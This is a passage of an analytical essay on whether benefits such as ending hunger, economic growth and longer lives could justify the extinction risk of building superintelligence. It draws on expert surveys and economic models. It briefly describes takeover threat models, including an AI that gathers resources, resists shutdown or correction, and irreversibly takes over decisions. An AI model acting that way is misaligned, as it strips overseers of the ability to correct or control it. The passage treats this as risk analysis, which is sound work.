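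India's weather service launched its own AI system in May 2026. It forecasts the monsoon's arrival in 3,196 local areas up to four weeks ahead, with an error of four days, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026). Down To Earth's *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (2026) reports that the monsoon then reached Kerala nine days later than the service had forecast, and that June's rainfall was about 40% below normal. By 10 July, farmers had sown 16% less land than by the same date in 2025. A good forecast can save a farmer's seed in such a year, but it can't replace the missing rain. Forecasting of this kind also doesn't require a superintelligence, so its benefits are no reason to build one.

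### How much risk ending hunger could justify

Suppose that all these doubts turn out to be mistaken and that the Singularity, if it goes well, ends hunger completely. Let D be the number of people hunger kills each year, and n the number of years by which the Singularity brings the end of hunger forward. The gain is then nD lives. If the Singularity also adds a probability q of extinction, the expected loss is q times the world's population, N. The gain and the loss are equal when

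q = nD / N

If hunger kills 9 million people a year, ending it 10 years sooner would save 90 million lives, or about 1.1% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If doing so adds more than a 1.1% risk of killing everyone, it would kill more people on average than it saves.

The widely quoted figure of 9 million deaths a year is old. It matches the 25,000 deaths a day from hunger and related causes that John Holmes, then the UN's humanitarian chief, cited in an article in the late 2000s. Related causes include diseases such as measles and diarrhoea that kill children because hunger has weakened them. Researchers attribute nearly half of deaths among children under five to undernutrition in this broad sense. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, so a share of 45% gives roughly 2.2 million deaths, not counting older children and adults. Malnutrition itself is the recorded cause of death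 for far fewer people, around 200,000 a year.

| Deaths counted | Deaths a year | Break-even risk if hunger ends 10 years sooner | Break-even risk if hunger ends 30 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger and related causes, older UN figure | 9 million | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Young children, undernutrition as a contributing cause | 2.2 million | 0.27% | 0.8% |
| Malnutrition as the direct cause | 200,000 | 0.02% | 0.07% |

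The calculation also assumes that hunger would otherwise keep killing people at the same rate. The UN agencies expect the number of hungry people to fall by about 20% between 2025 and 2030, or 4.4% a year. If deaths fell at that rate from 9 million a year, and the Singularity ended hunger in ten years instead of twenty, it would save about 47 million lives, and the break-even risk would be 0.6%.

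A bigger difficulty is what to assume about the alternative. If governments spent the $93 billion a year, most hunger might end before any Singularity, and n would be close to zero for the people this helped. An optimist can reply that governments haven't spent the money, and that a forecast should be based on what they will do. That argument is reasonable from an onlooker but much weaker from a government that could pay for the food itself, because the government would be using its own neglect to justify putting everyone at risk.

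Other omissions make the break-even risk too low. Many of those who die of hunger are small children, who lose more years than the average person would lose in an extinction. If a child saved from hunger gains 65 years and the average person alive today has 45 left, counting years instead of lives raises the break-even risk from 1.1% to 1.6%. Hunger also harms people it doesn't kill. WHO estimates that 150 million children under five have stunted growth. If a year of hunger is a fifth worse than a year without it, which is only a guess, ten years of hunger for 645 million people is equivalent to losing another 1.3 billion years of life. Including that loss raises the break-even risk to about 1.9%.

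On the other hand, the calculation assumes that hunger is certain to end if humanity survives. If the benefits have only a 50% chance of reaching the hungry, the 1.1% limit falls to 0.55%. The calculation also leaves out outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. It is based on the person-affecting view, and the limit would be far lower if the lives of later generations counted too.

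The sum also leaves out who bears the risk. More than nine people in ten are not hungry, and they would face the risk of extinction without getting this benefit. Someone about to starve might reasonably accept a very large risk, while a well-fed person might accept none. Adding up lives doesn't settle whether the starving may impose the risk on the well-fed, or whether the well-fed may refuse it on behalf of the starving.

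Even by the highest estimate, hunger kills about 0.1% of humanity each year, so ending it a decade sooner could outweigh only a small chance of killing everyone. Only benefits that nearly everyone would share, such as much longer lives, could justify accepting a risk of 10% or more.

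## What follows from not knowing the outcome

Every calculation about the Singularity needs an estimate of the risk of extinction, and many people doubt that anyone can give one. Vinge already thought nobody could forecast past the arrival of superhuman minds. Some people find this uncertainty reassuring, because they think there is no reason to fear an outcome that could be wonderful.

The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh argues this carefully in Arab News. He accepts that a catastrophe is possible but thinks people who predict one are projecting human habits onto something very different. Humans evolved under scarcity and tribal competition, which tied their intelligence to a desire for power, but a machine with a different origin need not share that desire. In his experience the most intelligent people are often among the kindest, so a far greater intelligence might find cruelty self-defeating.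 "We simply do not know", he writes, because nobody has observed intelligence on that scale.

The strongest form of the argument is that people need a reason to be afraid, and every reason offered is a guess about a mind unlike any they have met. People at least already know they want the benefits, such as cures and plentiful food.

Rafizadeh is right that nobody should treat destruction as certain. But if we can't predict from human nature whether a superintelligence would seek power, we can't infer that it would be kind from clever humans being kind either. Someone could equally argue that there is no reason to hope, because the outcome is uncertain and could be terrible. Geoffrey Hinton also starts from not knowing the outcome, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Rafizadeh. "We don't know what's going to happen. We should obviously be cautious", he told the BBC, according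 to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify either going ahead or stopping, so both Hinton and Rafizadeh need a further premise.

### Why ignorance is not a coin toss

Under the principle of indifference, people give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favour one. If the only possibilities considered are a good outcome and a bad one, the principle gives each a 50% chance.

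If someone treats every possible outcome as equally likely, the chance of a bad one depends only on how they divide up the possibilities. If they list two outcomes, good and bad, the chance of a bad one is 50%. If they list three (wonderful, much the same as now, and terrible), the chance of a terrible one is 33%. If they list one good outcome plus extinction, replacement by machines, disempowerment and loss of human character, the chance of a bad one is 80%.

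Using a numerical scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone knows only that the yearly risk of extinction is between 0 and 1%. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the risk is below 0.5%. But the same range can also be expressed as a 37% to 100% chance of surviving the century. If every chance of survival in that range is equally likely instead, there is a 62% chance that the yearly risk is below 0.5%.

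A 50% chance of success would also be a poor reason to go ahead. In the earlier gamble, success raised the value of everyone's remaining lives from 100 units to 150, and failure cut it to 0. At those odds, going ahead has an expected value of only 75 units. Success would have to be worth more than 200 units to justify going ahead.

### What people can infer about machine aims

People know something about what a superintelligence might do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review two claims that bear on Rafizadeh's hope.

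The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, where intelligence means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them. Such a machine might not keep a destructive goal. Bales and his co-authors answer that people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way, so it's unclear why machines would be different.

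The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for many different final goals. For example, a system built to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or buy computing power, and it couldn't prove any more theorems if someone switched it off. So even someone who doesn't know a superintelligence's final goals may expect it to gather resources and resist being shut down. This is a reason to think dangerous behaviour is more likely than a random draw from all possible goals would suggest.

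Both claims have critics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, and that their training and their makers' intentions will limit these. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, argues that people can build very capable systems that have no goals in the relevant sense. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as meant to show plausibility, not proof. That seems fair, and a plausible route to extinction is enough reason not to treat the risk as zero.

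### The value of waiting

People can usually adopt a postponed technology later, but they can't undo extinction. Waiting therefore has an option value, which is the extra value of keeping a choice open while learning more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this value in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as building on wild land.

Suppose the technology in the gamble has a 20% chance of being deadly. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 150 = 120 units, more than the 100 units from giving it up forever. But people could also study it for ten years first, losing 5 units of its benefits through the delay. If the research shows for certain whether the technology is deadly, they will go ahead only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 145 + 0.2 × 100 = 136 units.

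If research detects a deadly technology half the time, and never mistakes a safe one for deadly, waiting is worth 126. If it never detects a deadly one, waiting is worth 116, which is less than going ahead at once. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if research has more than a one-in-five chance of detecting the danger. People must also be willing to act on what they find. A company that would launch its system whatever the research showed gains nothing by waiting.

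Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model the adoption of a risky new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). The technology improves faster than the one it replaces, but nobody knows at first whether it is dangerous. If it is, a disaster happens at a random time. Some sectors that have adopted it then can't switch back, so they go on causing damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

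For example, suppose the chance that it is dangerous starts at 10%, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 20% a year. After t years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous is

0.1e^(−0.2t) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−0.2t))

This is 3.9% after five years and 1.5% after ten. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where the possible damage is small, and usually to speed up over time.

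The model implies that society should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. The benefit of adopting the technology today depends on its current productivity, but the damage would come later, after faster growth had made it larger. In this model, AI's rapid improvement can therefore be a reason to wait, although people who want to hurry towards the Singularity often cite it in support of their view.

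The model fits the Singularity only in part, because people in it survive the disaster and can stop adopting the technology. If the first disaster would kill everyone, a decade without one should reassure survivors much less. People in the basic model also learn just by waiting, whereas some facts about advanced AI may be discoverable only by building and testing it. This favours careful experiments over a complete halt.

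Delay isn't perfectly reversible either. People who die in the meantime stay dead, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

### Precaution and its limits

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the mild version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This counters the argument that we may go ahead because we don't know the outcome, but it leaves open how much protection is worth its cost.

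A stricter version requires whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would forbid every option, including doing nothing, since nobody can prove that going without the technology is safe. Delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths.

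Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, goes further than either version. Building a superintelligence could lead to extinction, so maximin seems to forbid it. But nuclear war or an engineered disease could also cause extinction in a world without superintelligence, and then maximin gives no reason to prefer building one or not building one. It also ignores probabilities, so it would forbid crossing a quiet road to collect a million dollars.

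The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suitable only when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a narrower precautionary principle. Someone who expects to die of old age unless superintelligence arrives will care a great deal about the possible gains, and so can reasonably reject maximin. They have more reason to reject it than someone who is content with an ordinary human lifespan.

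Expected value accounts for probability, but a tiny chance of a vast loss can still outweigh everything else. Bostrom's imagined supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, about 12 times the number of people now alive. By this reasoning, almost any experiment is too dangerous. The same reasoning could also justify recklessness, since someone can always suggest a one-in-a-trillion chance that the experiment would save that future.

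Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, very implausibly, to kill an inconceivably large number of people if refused. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. But the problem undermines the case for caution about AI only if that case relies on a tiny probability, and many people who study AI think the probability is far from tiny.

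### What people who study AI expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

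Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the researchers chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

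AI Impacts has also asked researchers to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from the first survey:

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
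| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So a researcher can expect the Singularity to go well and still put the risk far above the 1.1% that would cancel the benefit of ending hunger ten years sooner.

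In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a different outcome, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The higher figure is more relevant to the Singularity, because rapid progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

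Individual estimates vary even more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, supported the warning and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

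Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Both spoke in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample. At the extremes, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

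### Why the estimates disagree

Some of these people are estimating the chances of different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a figure of 46% from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, among its estimates of extinction risk, though it warns that people define "doom" differently. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave 46% as the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 20% as the chance that most humans die in that period.

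The surveys differ in a similar way about which outcomes they count. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity, even if civilisation survives, but not one in which machines rule and everybody lives. AI Impacts counts permanent disempowerment but not a disaster from which humanity recovers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing that much harm within five years.

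Hubinger's 10% covers one decade, while AI Impacts' main question has no time limit, so his figure is more alarming than 10% for all time. If a risk of 10% a decade continued for a century, the total would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. This isn't Hubinger's forecast, since he may expect most of the danger to fall in the years when machines first overtake people.

Even small changes in wording can change researchers' estimates. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different versions of its question. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, since any disaster caused by loss of control over AI is also a disaster caused by AI. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

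In *FAQ*, Grace discusses a far larger effect from another study. Some respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that researchers have seen this only once, to her knowledge, and that nobody has shown the lower figures to be more accurate. Both points are fair, but an effect this large is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as a measurement.

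Critics also suspect that worried people are more likely to answer, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. This kind of bias can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts, while researchers had averaged 16.2%.

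Grace points out that the invitations to her survey didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had thought little about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but many of the answers come from people who have barely considered the question. In the newest survey, only about 10% of the people invited responded, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

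The choice between median and mean matters because opinions vary so widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the main question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The median, 5%, doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, 16.2%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. He thinks they are probably repeating published polls, so a chatbot's estimate adds little to the evidence.

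This disagreement doesn't revive the argument from uncertainty, because being unsure about a risk doesn't make it go away. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0% or 20% should treat it as 10% in a decision they must make today. The disagreement does make waiting more valuable if research could show which side is right. Breaking the probability into steps, as *The Economics of p(doom)* does, can at least reveal where people disagree.

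### What the public would choose

Everyone would bear the risk, so it also matters what people outside the field want. In September 2026, Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico. Respondents could choose to pause AI development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or to continue it for significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30 to 40% in each country wanted to continue, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. More than half in every country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity.

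Experts tend to be more hopeful than the public about AI's ordinary effects. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years.

In the Politico poll, more people chose caution when asked to weigh benefits against risks. The poll doesn't show how they would choose if the benefit were a cure for their own illness, or how long a pause they would accept. Public First ran it within a week of Coxon's resignation, and people who wanted a pause had to agree that AI is already good enough. A poll with simpler wording in a quieter month might give a different result.

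## How much risk of extinction faster growth could justify

Faster economic growth could make nearly everyone richer, so it might justify a larger risk of extinction than ending hunger would. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. His answer depends mostly on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already comfortable.

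### When to switch the AI off

The working-paper version of Jones (2023) begins with an AI that people can run for as long as they like and then switch off. Each year it runs, it raises everyone's consumption at a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. For simplicity, people choose the number of years in advance and get all the growth and risk at once. If they survive, their consumption stays constant from then on.

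Running the AI for one more year raises consumption in every future year by g, but with probability δ it costs people all of those years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, so people should stop when

v = g / δ

Population size and the discount rate make no difference here, because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

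Jones starts v at 6. American regulators value preventing a death at about $10 million, a figure that economists infer largely from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 for each remaining year, or about six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes annually. This ratio applies to small risks. It means that someone would give up 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing a year of life.

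As people get richer, v rises. How fast it rises depends on γ, or risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), then v = 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance a year of killing everyone, so that g/δ is 10. With logarithmic utility, people should stop using the AI when 6 + log c = 10, which means log c is 4 and consumption is about 55 times as high as today. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Reaching that level of consumption takes 40 years, and the risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

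If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1. People should stop when v reaches 10, which happens when consumption is only 57% higher than today. Reaching that level takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, both the gain and the risk are roughly half as large.

If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a δ of 2%, then g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop using the AI immediately, even with logarithmic utility.

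Jones says both hazard rates are "completely made up", so the table shows the results of his formulas for four hazard rates, with growth still at 10% a year.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Best total risk, logarithmic utility | Best total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

With logarithmic utility, people would accept a higher total risk, 61%, from an AI that is ten times safer, because they would run it for 940 years. By then they would be about 10^41 times as rich as today. Nobody knows what such wealth would mean, so this result is a better reason to distrust logarithmic utility than to accept a 61% risk. If γ is 2, the invented hazard rates matter much less. Someone who stops at the best moment never takes a total risk above about 5.4%, no matter how dangerous the AI is or how fast it makes the economy grow.

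### What unlimited wealth is worth

The answers differ so much because utility is bounded when γ is above 1. With a γ of 2 and a starting value of 6, a person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 for the average American today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would therefore improve life by only a sixth. If living standards would otherwise stay as they are, that improvement would justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven.

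Living standards will probably keep rising without advanced AI, which lowers the limit further. In his second model, Jones compares never adopting the AI with adopting it and accepting a single, immediate chance of extinction. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With a γ of 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption is 7.1%, exactly half of one in seven, because ordinary growth would eventually provide half the benefit anyway.

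Houlden's Effective Altruism Forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) makes a similar correction to the first model by letting consumption grow by 2% a year when the AI is off. In one example, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

These are the highest acceptable risks in the working paper's second model:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
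|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is barely better than growth of 10% a year. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1.

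### Rich and poor

Extra money is worth more to poor people, so they have more to gain from growth. Suppose γ is 2 and the AI has a 2% chance a year of killing everyone. An average American should refuse to run it. But for someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 years of consumption, which is less than g/δ, which is 5. That person should want to run the AI for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Someone who consumes three times the American average should refuse even an AI with a 1% yearly risk.

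In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his research institute, SIEPR, Jones suggests for this reason that poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI than the United States.

He is probably right about the direction, but the formula gives the wrong result for the very poor. With a γ of 2, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that anyone who consumes less would be better off dead, but billions of people consume less and plainly value their lives. The starting value of 6 comes from data on Americans, so we can't use the model to estimate how much risk the world's poor would accept. They would also gain only if the growth reached them, and the model assumes that everyone gets the same share of it.

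### When AI also prevents deaths

Longer lives change the answer because the ceiling on well-being doesn't limit their value. Someone who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, and extinction would take away the same thing. In the first model, the chance of dying from disease and the chance of dying from AI add up, and only the total matters.

In the second model, Jones supposes that AI halves each person's chance of dying, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts later benefits by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Mortality and discounting together reduce the weight of each successive year by 2% without AI and by 1.5% with it. A constant level of well-being is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its yearly value without AI, and 1/0.015 = about 67 times with it. A 75% chance of getting 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer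 lives alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. Extra consumption accounts for the few remaining percentage points in the table.

The median respondent to AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%. If γ is 2 or 3, that is more risk than extra consumption alone could justify, but much less than extra consumption and halved mortality could justify together. So for someone who accepts the estimate, the economic case for going ahead depends almost entirely on medical progress.

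The model assumes mortality would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it 20 years later than AI, with no risk of extinction, the 25% limit would drop to about 8%. Bostrom's life-expectancy model allows for gains much larger than a doubling of lifespan, which would raise the limit.

### Growth that requires giving up control

Jones takes the risk of extinction as given. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner break it into steps. They consider "transformative AI", which could do every economically valuable task better than people can. In the April 2026 version of the paper, p1 is the probability that such an AI arrives within a given period, and p2 is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions. The probability that it is misaligned from the start is p3. If its goals are good at first, p4 is the probability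 that it resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong. The chance of "doom", meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is then

p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

If every probability is 0.5, the first term is 0.125 and the second is 0.0625, for a total of about 19%. The chance that AI takes over and everything goes well is 6%. In the remaining 75% of cases, the AI never arrives or never takes over.

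Growiec and Prettner call it "radically agnostic" to give every step in their formula a probability of 0.5, but the total then depends on how many steps the formula has. The same problem arises whenever people treat possibilities as equally likely. The paper gets a similar total of about 20% by assuming that transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over.

Growiec and Prettner claim that explosive growth is impossible without the takeover step. Production depends on decisions as well as physical work, so if people keep making the important decisions, they limit how fast it can go. Suppose a project takes ten days of work that machines can do and one day of human decisions. If the machines become a thousand times faster, the project still takes slightly more than a day, which is only about 11 times faster than before. Companies and armies that kept people in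 charge would also be at a disadvantage against those that did not.

This argument applies to an explosion in growth, but the paper accepts that AI could make the economy grow somewhat faster with people still in charge. If utility is bounded, this might be nearly as good as an explosion. In Jones's second model with a γ of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption would justify only about 2.4 percentage points of extra extinction risk, so people who could have 10% growth and keep control would have little reason to give up control for faster growth.

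The claim is less convincing about how much control people would have to give up. Shareholders leave nearly all of a company's decisions to its managers but can still dismiss them. Growiec and Prettner, however, expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because machines' abilities would grow much faster than people's and because a machine with goals of its own would try to stay switched on. If they are right, even their best outcome, in which a benevolent AI makes everyone rich, leaves humans without control.

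### Why one estimate is so low

Growiec and Prettner then imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and, in their main example, by 30% with one. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year and has a risk aversion of 1.5. Under these assumptions, the planner should accept a takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

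The paper also considers an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. The planner accepts this if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that counts for about 0.28% of the whole future, so this is the same limit as before. Anyone who thinks people born two centuries from now matter as much as people today should reject this trade-off. If the risk instead keeps rising as people consume more, the planner never accepts a takeover.

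The 0.28% limit is far below any of the limits in Jones's table, even though a planner with a risk aversion (γ) of 1.5 should accept more risk than one with a γ of 2. The limit is lower because Growiec and Prettner value life much more highly than Jones does. They measure consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and their results imply that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life would be worth $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones derives from regulators' figures.

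If people instead consume 16 times what they need to survive, the same formula gives a year of life the value of 6 that Jones uses, and the planner's limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. With a risk aversion of 2, the limit is about 8%. So the paper is weak evidence that fast growth could justify almost no risk.

### What safety would be worth

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of each year's consumption for ever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Correcting the value of life lowers this only to about 80%. Giving up 87.5% is less extravagant than it sounds because consumption grows by 30% a year, so the remaining eighth would match today's consumption within seven years. Few people could live on so little until then, however.

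Growiec and Prettner add that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even if Yann LeCun is right that the risk is tiny. This comparison is misleading because the calculation assumes that AI has already taken over and then adds two separate 1% chances of disaster. Earlier in the paper, they illustrate LeCun's position with only a 1-in-200 chance of a takeover. Someone who thinks a takeover is that unlikely would pay far less to make it safe.

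In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. He compares it to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of GDP a year, counting only the benefit to people already alive.

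These sums are the most it could be worth paying to remove the whole risk, but money might remove only part of it. In Jones's main example, AI poses a 1% risk, and people can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of them it is zero.

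The 15.8% figure looks much too high. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. If it included all ten years' costs, the main example would justify no spending. Spending 15.8% would be right only if the initial risk were 10% instead of 1%.

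According to the published chapter, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of its scenarios. That could still be true if the risk is near the 10% in AI Impacts' survey, or if the first few billion dollars would achieve much more than the model assumes. The second condition is plausible because people have spent so little so far. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. According to Gilson (2026), Jones declines to give an exact figure for the right amount.

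### Who decides and who counts

All these models have a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests. In reality, a few executives and politicians may decide, and they may be unusually willing to gamble. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that the entrepreneurs who design AI may not share the average person's tolerance for risk. In his second model, someone with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a 35% risk for 10% growth, while someone with a γ of 2 would accept 4.9%. If the first person runs an AI company and takes the 35% risk, the second bears it too.

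A planner could also stop at the right time, but a company racing against rivals might not. The 4% risk in Jones's first model depends on people switching the AI off after four and a half years and keeping all the wealth it created. If they couldn't switch it off, the 1% annual risk would continue, and the total risk of extinction would reach 33% after 40 years, whatever the value of γ.

The models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and would therefore accept less risk. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for treating it as worse. A population that loses a tenth of its members every generation can replace them by having more children. One that faces a 10% chance of extinction every generation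 has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 generations, however many children its members have.

In these models, the future after extinction has zero value. That is reasonable if nothing valuable would be left. But suppose machines survived and their future were worth half as much as the human future that AI would have made possible. The loss from extinction would then be half as large, and Jones's 4.9% limit would double to 9.8%. The limit would fall if extinction also destroyed something valuable that the models leave out.

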